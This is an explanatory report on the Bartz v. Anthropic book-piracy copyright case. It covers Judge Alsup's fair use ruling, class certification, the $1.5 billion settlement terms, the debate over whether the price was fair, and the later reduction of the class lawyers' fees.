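# The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement: criticism and defense

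## The ruling and the settlement, June to October 2025

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright case about how Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, obtained millions of books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed it on August 19, 2024, in the federal district court in San Francisco. They brought it as a class action, a suit in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position and the result binds everyone who does not opt out. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class action settlement in history.

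Authors, publishers and lawyers have since disputed whether the settlement's price is fair, how to divide the money, and what the case left undecided. Most of their arguments go back to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 23, 2025 on fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission or payment. Alsup found that fair use covered training AI on books but did not cover building a library out of pirated copies.

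### How Anthropic got its books

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup described how Anthropic acquired pirated books. He wrote that the company could have bought books from the start but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In January or February 2021, another co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers unauthorized copies of books. In July 2022, Anthropic added at least two million from another such site, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic knew each time that the copies were pirated.

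Engineers trained various language models on sets of books from these files. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had headed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files in one central library, which it planned to keep "forever".

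### The three parts of the ruling

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor depends heavily on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original.

Anthropic asked Alsup to decide fair use before trial. It argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training, and that this use excused every copy made along the way. The authors answered that building a permanent library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with the authors, so he had to judge the training copies, the scans and the pirated library separately.

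Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and who may have to pay to get a book but owes nothing each time they remember it or draw on it in their own work. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. This made no difference, because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic filtered the model's output before it reached the public. He also assumed that AI would bring a flood of competing books, but likened that complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. The authors also argued that free training would deprive them of license fees. Alsup accepted that a market in training licenses could develop but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Only the expressive nature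 of the books weighed against Anthropic.

Alsup ruled that the scans were fair use because they changed the books' format, which saved space and made the text searchable. Anthropic had bought each print copy and could keep it. It destroyed the print copy when it made the file, so the number of copies did not rise, and no evidence showed that any file had left the company. Alsup rejected Anthropic's broader argument that the scans were fair because they served training.

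All four fair use factors went against Anthropic on the pirated library. The company had paid nothing, it had kept full copies of books even after deciding never to train on them, and each pirated copy displaced demand for a paid one. Alsup also doubted that anyone could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even to put the copy to a fair use at once and then delete it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so the ruling rests on Anthropic having kept a general-purpose library.

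Only Anthropic had asked for a ruling, so Alsup read the evidence in the authors' favor. He declined to clear the company but did not yet enter a judgment against it. A jury would still have to hear the facts about the pirated copies and set the damages. He added that Anthropic's later purchase of some of the same books would not excuse the theft, though it might reduce what the company owed.

### Why the class mattered

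On their own, the three writers who sued could not have threatened Anthropic financially. The Copyright Act lets an owner choose statutory damages, which are set per infringed work and require no proof of loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000, but the minimum drops to $200 for an innocent infringer, one who reasonably believed the copying was lawful, and the maximum rises to $150,000 for a willful one. Five of the plaintiffs' books were in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, so the writers could have won at most $750,000 in statutory damages.

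On July 17, 2025, in the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup certified a class of everyone who owned the right to reproduce a book in either download, provided the book met certain conditions. The class includes publishers as well as authors. A writer who signed the right over to a publisher in exchange for royalties still belongs to it as a "beneficial" owner. Alsup rejected a proposed class for Books3 because the files carried too little information to identify many of the books (one file was named just "math"). He rejected another for scanned books because the June ruling had disposed of most of those claims.

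Anthropic had objected that certification exposed it to "ruinous" damages, which it calculated at $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Alsup replied that appeals court precedent barred him from refusing to certify a class on the ground that the potential liability was enormous. He also saw no sign that Anthropic's state of mind had differed from one book to the next, so a jury could decide willfulness once for all of them. A single finding could therefore multiply the total damages. For the 482,460 works that eventually qualified, the possible totals are as follows.

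| Award per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum, innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum, willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The bottom row shows the legal maximum rather than a forecast, since a judge can reduce a verdict that far exceeds the evidence. It was still large enough to change Anthropic's position. Avery Williams, a litigator at McKool Smith, told The Recorder that the potential damages might soon give Anthropic a motive to settle. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for readers outside the United States, calls this "bet-the-company" litigation and gives that as the reason Anthropic settled after winning on training.

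The order of events fits that reading. Nelson, Geman and colleagues, who are class counsel (the lawyers the court appointed to represent the class), write in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that the two sides had tried mediation around the end of May 2025, before either ruling, and failed. After certification, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the class and Alsup to pause the case in the meantime. Alsup refused on August 11, with a trial set for December 1. The parties returned to mediation that month under the former judge Layn Phillips and signed binding terms on August 25.

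### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files and is paying for 482,460 works, about one work for every fifteen files. Several filters, each with a legal or practical reason, account for the difference.

Some files were duplicates. The law allows one award per work, however many copies the infringer took, and Anthropic held five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Its engineers had tried to take from PiLiMi only what LibGen lacked, but popular titles still appeared in both. Class counsel also had to leave out any book for which the pirate site had supplied only an empty file.

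To qualify, a book also needed an ISBN or an ASIN. An ISBN identifies a particular edition of a published book, and an ASIN is Amazon's own product number, which covers many self-published ebooks. These numbers made it possible to match pirated files to US Copyright Office records without opening millions of files by hand.

The last requirement for class membership was copyright registration. Copyright exists without registration, but an owner can claim statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The class definition adopted that test, so every member could claim a fixed sum without proving an individual loss. It also required registration within five years of first publication, because courts presume that a registration certificate issued in that period is valid. Many foreign publishers never register their books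 in the United States. Anthropic copied those books in the same way as the rest, but they are outside the class, and their owners keep any claims they have.

Class counsel, from Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, spent thousands of hours with their experts matching these records to produce the Works List, the definitive list of covered books. Anthropic could then add titles. The agreed price covered up to 500,000 works, so the company could have added some 17,000 more and freed itself from claims over them at no extra cost. It added none, which Nelson, Geman and colleagues take as strong evidence that the list is sound. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes Anthropic looked for missing titles as hard as class counsel did. Both sides agreed to treat every listed work as meeting the conditions, so claimants have to prove only that they own the rights.

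### The terms

The parties signed the full *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on September 5, 2025. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest in four installments:

- $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval
- $300 million within five business days of final approval
- $450 million by September 25, 2026
- $450 million by September 25, 2027

The last two payments are due earlier if Anthropic completes certain financing rounds. No money goes back to the company, even if some owners never come forward. Money from an uncashed check goes first to the other owners of the same book and then to the owners of other works on the list.

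Most accounts give the payment as $3,000 per work, a figure that assumed 500,000 works. The final count was 482,460, so the $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,109 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025) and Wolters Kluwer both incorrectly describe the $3,000 as what remains after those deductions. Authors who share their rights with a publisher also share the payment.

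Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with every copy made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it is legally required to preserve them longer. It keeps its scans of purchased books. The company also stated in the agreement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had written in June that Anthropic trained various models on parts of both collections. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

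In exchange, the class gives up its claims over copying of the listed books, including their use in training, up to August 25, 2025. This release does not cover Claude's output or anything Anthropic does after that date. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) adds that the company gets no license for future training.

A class settlement needs a judge's approval because it binds people who took no part in the talks. Alsup withheld approval at a first hearing on September 8, then sent the lawyers 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages. He granted preliminary approval on September 25, which allowed the lawyers to notify the class and collect claims. He gave his reasons on October 17 in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). He wrote that the plaintiffs had a strong case on the downloading but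 could still lose. A jury might accept fair use, or might find that Anthropic had reasonably believed the downloading was fair use and award $200 per work, and any verdict would face appeals. He was more cautious than in July, when he had written that the fair-use ruling made Anthropic's liability for all the pirated copies clear.

Alsup moved to inactive status, and the court randomly reassigned the case to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). She heard the parties on May 14, 2026, and approved the settlement on July 20 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

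## The argument over the price, from September 2025

The settlement is near the bottom of the range a jury could have awarded. The $1.5 billion is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $362 million for the 482,460 works, and 2% of the $72 billion maximum. Critics who call the price too low usually compare it with the maximum, and defenders compare it with the minimum. Anthropic and its allies had argued before the settlement that statutory damages were unfair because they do not depend on what the authors lost.

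### Objections that Anthropic paid too little

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California received 54 objections and comments. In the final approval order, Judge Martínez-Olguín listed 20 objectors who thought the sum too low. One of them, Ruben Lee, called it "paltry", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026). Another, an author named Hampton, wrote 25 of the books in the settlement. The Dam's *Authors file objections to Anthropic book settlement* put her share at about $75,000, against as much as $3.75 million if she sued alone and a jury awarded the maximum for every book.

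Other objectors argued that Anthropic had gained more from the piracy than it was paying, and that the sum was too small to deter a company of its size. One, quoted by the copyright blogger Currier, complained that the deal let a multi-billion dollar company "buy" its way out at a "discounted" rate.

Press critics had made the same point within months of the settlement. Ashley Belanger's *Judge: Anthropic's $1.5B settlement is being shoved "down the throat of authors"* (2025) reported fears that Anthropic would pay too little, given that investors valued it at $183 billion. Eileen Pomeroy wrote *Anthropic's Deal with Book Authors Won't Be Enough* for the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration. She noted that the valuation was more than 100 times the payout, and that Anthropic was paying for only about 500,000 of seven million pirated works. That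 second comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the seven million files were duplicates and the owners of books outside the settlement gave up no claims.

Some objectors wanted a different kind of remedy. Hale asked that the AI itself be deleted, and DesJardins wanted to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement could not provide such remedies. Dale Carson argued that books with a "more important function" than fiction and humor should earn more. Class counsel answered that Anthropic had downloaded millions of files at a time without regard to the value of any one title.

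### Whether Anthropic's later wealth changes the answer

The settlement was about 0.8% of Anthropic's value in September 2025 but less than 0.1% of its value at the close of its first day of public trading, November 19, 2026. That day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future, and in mid-2025 Anthropic had much less money available. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification* (2025), Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company had raised $15 billion since its founding, would take in at most $5 billion in revenue that year and expected a loss. The settlement therefore cost Anthropic at least 30% of a year's revenue and a tenth of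 all the money it had raised. An award of $30,000 per work, the top of the ordinary range, would have come to $14.5 billion, nearly all the money it had raised.

The authors' claims were also for fixed sums per copied work and gave them no right to a share of the company. The $150,000 maximum does not rise when an infringer gets richer. Anthropic's later success therefore does not by itself make the 2025 settlement a bad bargain.

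Anthropic's later wealth matters to one part of the bargain, the risk that the company could not pay. Martínez-Olguín counted changes in a defendant's financial position among the risks of continuing the case, and a class member named Bond, who supported the settlement, worried about Anthropic's ability to pay even the agreed sum. That risk has largely gone. Appeals from a December 2025 trial could easily have lasted until the company's stock-market debut, by which time it could probably have paid a $14.5 billion judgment. In hindsight, anyone who accepted less in 2025 for fear of bankruptcy gave up too much. Class counsel might have guarded against this by asking for a payment that grew with the company. Under the agreement, new financing can bring the installments forward but cannot increase them.

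The argument about deterrence depends instead on how the likely penalty compares with the cost of getting a book lawfully, because a company deciding whether to pirate the book will weigh the two. A penalty of about $3,100 is far more than almost any book costs. But pirating also saved Anthropic time, when time may have been very valuable to it. If so, even a penalty hundreds of times the cover price might not have changed its decision.

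### The case that certification forced Anthropic to pay

The best figure for those who think the price is too high came from Alsup. He said at the preliminary approval hearing that damages could have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" per book, since Anthropic could lawfully have bought and scanned used copies. At $10 each, damages for the 482,460 works would total $4.8 million, and Anthropic is paying more than 300 times that.

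The remark describes actual loss, but the owners could choose statutory damages instead, which are at least $200. There is also a reason to award more than the loss. If infringers owed only the price of the book, those who were caught would pay no more than buyers, and the rest would pay nothing.

Anthropic objected mainly to how certification multiplied these sums. On July 31, 2025, it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to review the class before trial. Appeals courts may hear such petitions early in a "death-knell" situation, where certification would effectively end a case regardless of its merits. In the petition, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025), Anthropic complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits". The company argued that ownership, registration,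 copyright validity and damages all differed from book to book. Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025) reports that Anthropic also accused Alsup of rushing the schedule and encouraging settlement talks earlier than judges usually allow. In its earlier request for a pause, Anthropic (2025) had called itself the smallest of the AI developers facing such suits.

Part of the pressure came from the rules on appeals. A company that loses at trial normally has to post a bond guaranteeing payment while it appeals, and Rao thought Anthropic "very unlikely" to obtain one for the full possible damages. In theory, a large verdict could therefore have ruined the company before any higher court reviewed the case. The class replied that the two sides had agreed to cap the bond at $5 billion, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate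 Appeal* (2025). The cap reduced the danger, but $5 billion was still as much as Anthropic's expected revenue for the year.

Five technology trade groups, including TechNet (2025), supported the petition. They wrote that damages of $150,000 per work "with no showing of actual harm" would make almost any defendant settle, even if the risk of losing was small. They calculated that the total for seven million claimants could exceed Switzerland's annual output. They also cited research finding that virtually all certified class actions that reach the eve of trial settle, so the appeals court might never decide the legal questions. The groups' members include AI developers with similar cases pending, which gave them a direct interest in the outcome.

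Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who favor wide access to their work, filed a separate brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and two library associations. They too warned of a death knell, but their more distinctive argument was that many authors think AI training is fair use or want their books to circulate freely, and that certification had them represented by three writers who disagreed with them. The groups faulted Alsup for asking almost nothing about who owned the seven million books or what those owners wanted. The Authors Guild (2025) and three other writers' organizations filed a brief supporting the class.

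Alsup answered on August 11 in the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025). He called Anthropic's prediction a "doomsday calculation" that assumed it would lose badly at every stage, when a jury might still clear it completely. If it did lose big, he wrote, that would be "because what it did wrong was also big". He also complained that Anthropic would not say which of the pirated books it had used for training, the use on which it had won. For all the court knew, most of them had never been used that way. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the petition when the parties settled two weeks later.

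The trade groups overstated the danger, because the final list was about a fifteenth of the seven million they had assumed. Even so, a possible $72 billion was nearly five times everything Anthropic had raised, and it very likely influenced the decision to settle. That pressure does not by itself make the price excessive. If Anthropic had lost at trial without persuading the jury that its infringement was innocent, it would have owed at least $362 million on these works. Class certification therefore pushed it into paying at most about $1.1 billion above that minimum to avoid the chance of a much larger award. Without a class, most of the owners would have had no practical way to collect anything.

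### Why class counsel and both judges defended the price

Class counsel replied that the objectors were comparing a certain payment with a verdict the class might never have won. The *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* added to the risks Alsup had listed when he gave preliminary approval. The Ninth Circuit or Alsup might have decertified the class before trial. If the class had won, an appeals court would have considered fair use afresh, and a judge could have reduced a very large award.

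Both judges found this persuasive. Alsup's early doubts were mostly about how the claims process would work, and once he had seen the plan he said, "I don't see how you can get a better deal." He also compared the award with the proposed Google Books settlement, which another judge rejected in 2011. That deal offered at most about a tenth as much per book and would have released claims over future conduct too. Martínez-Olguín wrote that the objections did not rest on "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". She cited earlier warnings that enormous statutory damages for a large class may violate the constitutional right to due process. She therefore treated the size of the potential damages, which the trade groups had used to attack the class, as a reason for the class to accept less.

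Authors' and publishers' organizations also backed the deal. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stressed that the award is four times the minimum and sets "no ceiling" on later claims against Anthropic or anyone else. The Publishers Association and the International Publishers Association told the court that the settlement sent AI companies a message about piracy. Andrea Bartz said much the same in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). The organizations' knowledge of the book trade gives their support weight, but they were not neutral. Author and publisher representatives had helped class counsel design the payment plan, and the same lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the Guild's case against OpenAI.

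By a rough calculation, going to trial would be better for the class on average if it had more than about a 10% chance of winning $30,000 per work and keeping that sum through appeals, assuming the only other outcome was a loss. For the full $150,000, the figure is about 2%. Neither chance is absurdly high, given that Alsup thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading. But an award of $750 per work would have left them with less than a quarter of the settlement, even if they were sure to win.

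So the answer depends on how likely a large award was, and the evidence on that is thin. Class counsel cited a study by Brady, Germano and Sprigman which found that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. But few of those cases can have involved a company that knowingly downloaded millions of pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks stay of class action suit by Bartz book authors* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, pointed to a $1 billion award, then still under challenge, against the internet provider Cox Communications for about 10,000 works, or roughly $100,000 each. The blog also had ChatGPT and Claude run simulations, which gave a 95% chance of an award of at least $1 billion and a 10% to 14% chance of at least $100 billion. The simulations are of little use as forecasts because they predate the Works List, and $100 billion exceeds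 the legal maximum for the works that ended up on it.

The case for accepting the price is therefore good but not conclusive. A class willing to gamble might reasonably have held out for more, but lawyers acting for hundreds of thousands of people had reason to be cautious, especially since a loss would have left them all with nothing.

### What the claims rate shows about consent

By March 19, 2026, owners had claimed 264,809 works, or 54% of the list. Four weeks later the total was 440,490, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that some estimates put participation in class actions at usually below 10%. Class counsel called the March figure proof that "the class has spoken", and Martínez-Olguín described the response as overwhelmingly favorable. Claimants share the money for unclaimed works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates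 that each claimed work will receive about $3,127 after deductions.

The 91.3% is a share of books, so it can't be used to work out what share of authors took part, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) also noted. A book counts as claimed when its publisher claims it, even if its author has never heard of the settlement. Class counsel had said in March that some of the largest class members had yet to file, so bulk claims from publishers probably explain much of the late jump of 176,000 works.

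Filing a claim also does not mean that the owner thinks the price is fair. Members who had not opted out by the February 9 deadline were bound by the deal whether or not they filed, so even someone who thought $3,000 was far too low had good reason to claim it.

The number of people who opted out is better evidence. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list. But opting out was hard for an author with one or two books, who would have had to find a lawyer willing to sue Anthropic over them. Hampton and another objector, Chakanga, also argued that the official notice steered people toward settling. They objected to its warning that those who opted out would "not receive any payment", because it did not make clear that those people could win more in court. Class counsel replied that the warning referred to payment from the settlement, and that the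 notice gave the full range of possible damages, $200 to $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín agreed that the notice was adequate.

Two late opt-outs show that missing the deadline does not necessarily mean an author accepted the settlement. Esquivel, an author who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, could not understand the notice and learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. Her nephew and co-author, Castells, never received the notice. Martínez-Olguín let both opt out. She refused seven other late requests noted by the administrator and class counsel, and one from the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman, who had received at least one mailing.

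The large publishers' conduct is better evidence about the price. They had lawyers, many books each and enough money to bring their own suits, and outside firms were openly recruiting people to opt out. The opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, so no publisher with a large share of the list can have left. If these companies had thought their claims were worth anything near $150,000 per book, they would have had a strong financial reason to opt out.

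Class counsel also defended the price by pointing to outsiders they described as "clamoring to get in", among them eight Italian publishers whose books did not qualify. This is weaker evidence than counsel suggested, because owners of unregistered books generally cannot claim statutory damages. They would find $3,000 attractive even if it was too little for owners who can claim those damages.

### Whether the deal favors rich AI companies

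The statutory minimum does not depend on a company's size, so a startup that had copied the same books would also face at least $362 million in damages, or $96 million if it could prove that its infringement was innocent. Anthropic could raise that much in a single financing round, but most startups could not, and the lawsuit would put them out of business.

Timing makes the inequality worse. Anthropic was a young startup when it downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, but it didn't have to pay until 2025, when investors were ready to cover the settlement. If a newcomer did the same now, after a widely publicized $1.5 billion settlement, owners would probably sue it long before it could afford to pay. Companies that pirated early and prospered therefore keep an advantage despite the settlement.

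The usual reply is that the settlement made Anthropic pay for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a startup may buy books and scan them without permission. At his figure of $1 to $10 per book, copies of all 482,460 works would cost between $0.5 million and $5 million. Scanning would add to that, but the total would probably still be far below the statutory minimum damages for pirating them. The settlement did not make buying and scanning more expensive, and it gave Anthropic no license that a competitor lacks.

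This reply is strong as long as Alsup's view of training holds, but other courts do not have to follow it. A small company that relies on his view risks being sued, and the cost of a defense is itself a barrier. TechNet and the other trade groups doubted that any but the largest companies could afford to fight such a case to the end. The law professor Carys Craig, whose work PPC Land cites, has warned that tighter copyright limits on training would also favor powerful companies. That would result from requiring licenses for training, which neither the ruling nor the settlement does.

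Even so, several critics want licensing. Two objectors, Story and Burke-Garcia, asked for the settlement to include a system for licensing authors' works, and Martínez-Olguín answered that this was outside the settlement's scope. Pomeroy thought the complications of the settlement might encourage AI companies to buy licenses in advance. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a group that supports local journalism, told her that news organizations should organize collectively, as book authors had. Until then, news organizations had mostly negotiated one at a time. The *Washington Post*, the *Guardian* and *The Atlantic* signed deals with OpenAI, while the *New York Times* and Ziff Davis sued it.

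Collective licensing would spare a startup from finding and bargaining with each owner, but its effect on competition would depend on the fee. At a flat $3,000 per book, the same list would cost almost $1.5 billion, which only a very rich company could pay. A startup could much more easily afford a fee set as a share of revenue.

The settlement gives other AI developers a figure to bargain from. When Martínez-Olguín held her hearing in May 2026, Claims Journal's *Judge Considers Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Authors' Lawsuit* (2026) described *Bartz* as the first major settlement among dozens of US suits over AI training. By then, major publishers had brought a new case against Meta.

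## The argument over lawyers' fees and the publishers' share, from September 2025

The lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement come out of the $1.5 billion before any money reaches the books' owners. A traditionally published book usually has two owners, the author and the publisher. At the first approval hearing, on September 8, 2025, Judge Alsup worried that authors would lose out to both the lawyers and the publishers.

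### Alsup's fear of a deal behind the scenes

Class counsel first proposed classes that left publishers out. Alsup foresaw trouble where authors had signed all their rights away, so he included publishers in the class he certified. On August 11 the firms Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak joined the plaintiffs' side as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel", according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors v. Anthropic Copyright Piracy Lawsuit Speeds Ahead* (2025). The settlement agreement then added two "Authors' Coordination Counsel", Cowan DeBaets and Fairmark Partners, and set up a working group to advise on the claims process that included the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers. A draft notice to the class listed all six firms, including class counsel's, as "The Lawyers Representing You".

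Alsup had appointed only two of them. At the hearing he asked Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey what the guilds and publishers were arranging "behind the scenes". He feared that authors would have to accept a fixed percentage even if their contracts entitled them to everything. He also said that lawyers other than class counsel would get "not one penny" from the fund. When Nelson asked to return to that point later, Alsup softened his answer to "probably never".

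Nelson replied that publishing contracts follow norms, and that an agreed baseline would make it easier for authors and publishers to file claims. In written answers later that month, class counsel said the working group's aim was a fair division that respected existing contracts. The author groups and Maria Pallante of the publishers' association filed declarations about their part in the working group. Class counsel said that none of these organizations had received or would receive any compensation. The next draft of the notice named only class counsel as the class's lawyers.

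### The December memorandum

In December 2025 class counsel asked for $300 million in fees, 20% of the fund. Alsup was about to take inactive status and would not decide the request, but on December 23 he set out his objections for his successor in *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

The petition called the $300 million a "20% fee to Class Counsel". Alsup worked out from the supporting papers that class counsel would keep $225 million and the other $75 million would go to Edelson, Oppenheim & Zebrak, and Cowan DeBaets. Courts often test a fee by its multiplier, which is the fee divided by what the lawyers would have earned at their hourly rates. Alsup calculated that the request would give class counsel a multiplier of about 8 and the other three firms multipliers of about 11, 14 and 96.

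He thought class counsel could and should have done most of the three firms' work. The court had never checked those firms for conflicts of interest, and the official notice had not warned class members that anyone but class counsel would ask for a share. Publishers would normally pay their own lawyers, so charging this work to the fund would favor them over everyone else in the class.

Anthropic could cancel the settlement if too many owners opted out. Alsup's most serious concern was a "genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms inflated fees for using their influence to keep publishers and authors in the class. If so, the large publishers' decision to stay would be weaker evidence that they thought the price was fair. But Alsup was describing a risk, and Martínez-Olguín later found no sign of fraud or collusion in the settlement.

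He also felt that class counsel had not been open with him. In September he had asked whether any lawyer expected payment from anyone. Class counsel answered that no one, including the coordination counsel, would receive anything except through a fee petition to the court. The later request was consistent with that answer, but class counsel had not mentioned that the firms would divide the fee by percentage. The December papers also disclosed a plan to pass $137,431 to two more firms, which the Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA) had hired.

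Alsup's memorandum opposed paying the three firms anything, even out of class counsel's own award, but did not itself refuse the fees. He ordered every firm seeking fees to disclose any fee-sharing agreements or proposals within a week. He also recommended giving class members more time to opt out or object, so they could consider the disclosures. The deadline in the original *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC notice* was January 7, 2026, and the court later moved it to February 9.

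### From $300 million to $101.6 million

Class counsel lowered their request to $187.5 million on March 19, 2026, in response to the court's concerns and other challenges, according to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026). Martínez-Olguín cut the amount further in July. The last column below divides each sum by the 440,490 works that owners had claimed by April.

| Stage | Fee | Share of fund | Cost per claimed work |
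|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the settlement agreement | $375 million | 25% | $851 |
| Request, December 2025 | $300 million | 20% | $681 |
| Request, March 2026 | $187.5 million | 12.5% | $426 |
| Award, July 2026 | $101.6 million | 6.8% | $231 |

The reduction in lawyers' fees from $300 million to the final award was worth about $450 per claimed work, or $225 to an author who splits the money equally with a publisher.

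Federal courts in California can base class action fees on a percentage of the settlement fund, usually starting at 25%, or on the lawyers' hours. In the final approval order, Martínez-Olguín rejected the percentage method because it would give class counsel a windfall. A settlement like this one grows with the number of books it covers, but the lawyers' work does not grow as fast. Proving that Anthropic downloaded LibGen, for example, takes about the same effort whether the files contain 50,000 qualifying books or 500,000.

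She instead used the lodestar, which is the lawyers' reasonable hours multiplied by their reasonable hourly rates. Class counsel reported 22,490.6 hours up to December 1, 2025, and projected another 11,891 through February 2027, for a total of 34,381.6. Their rates ranged from $550 to $2,250 an hour. The lodestar came to $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour.

The reduced request of $187.5 million was still 6.92 times the lodestar. Martínez-Olguín compared it with two other large settlements in the same district, where the multipliers were 1.99 and 2.5. She chose 3.75, which gave a fee of $101,561,111, or about $2,950 per hour. She justified a fee well above the hourly rates by citing the size of the recovery, the quality of the work and the risk class counsel had taken in a new area of law, where they could have earned nothing.

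The lawyers had a reasonable case for more. They had worked efficiently, and paying by the hour can penalize lawyers who settle quickly. Their investigation had also uncovered the full extent of the downloading, which enlarged the class. Martínez-Olguín answered that any adequate class counsel would do these things, and that a multiplier already rewards a fast settlement. One precedent favored a percentage. Another judge in the district had awarded 20% in a $1.976 billion settlement with college athletes. But class counsel told her that the multiplier there was 3.3 or 3.4, so by that measure the *Bartz* lawyers did slightly better.

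Eight people objected to the fee request. Two of them, Bond and Miles, had written to support the settlement itself. The main complaint was that class counsel could have won more for the class, and Martínez-Olguín rejected it for the same reasons she rejected the objections to the settlement amount. She also thought the objectors gave too little weight to the risk the lawyers had taken. Outside the court, Wolters Kluwer had called the 25% originally requested a "staggering sum".

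A better objection to the final award is that over a third of class counsel's hours were projected. At the average rate, about $35 million of the fee pays for work after December 1, 2025. By then Anthropic had agreed to pay and Alsup had given preliminary approval, so there was much less risk for the fee to reward. Martínez-Olguín did hold back 10% of the fee, about $10 million, until class counsel account for the distribution. She may keep some or all of it for the class if their actual time falls short of the projection.

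She also awarded the three named plaintiffs $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 each they had requested. In the case that came closest to justifying a larger sum, the plaintiffs had risked retaliation at work, and she saw no evidence of that risk here. She accepted that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson had spent considerable time sitting for depositions, travelling to hearings and helping negotiate how to divide the money. The reduction saved the class $105,000, about 24 cents per claimed work.

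### The excluded firms' appeals

Martínez-Olguín gave the firms outside class counsel no fees, for the reasons in Alsup's memorandum. She also denied reimbursement of $340,000 that lawyers outside class counsel had contributed toward the cost of the case.

Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak appealed to the Ninth Circuit just before the August 19 deadline (Cader, *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, 2026). Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reported two notices of appeal, from firms on the publishers' and authors' sides, both limited to fees. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

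These appeals need not hold up payments to the class. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* pointed out that, under the settlement agreement, an appeal that concerns only fees or the named plaintiffs' awards does not delay the settlement's effective date. A class member's appeal against the settlement itself is a separate matter. If the firms win, their money would presumably come from either class counsel's award or the rest of the fund, and the owners would lose money only in the second case.

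### How authors and publishers divide an award

The settlement pays the same amount for every claimed work, and the owners of each work divide it. For trade books (books sold to general readers), the default is half to the author and half to the publisher. Owners can choose the default or claim the percentage their contract gives them.

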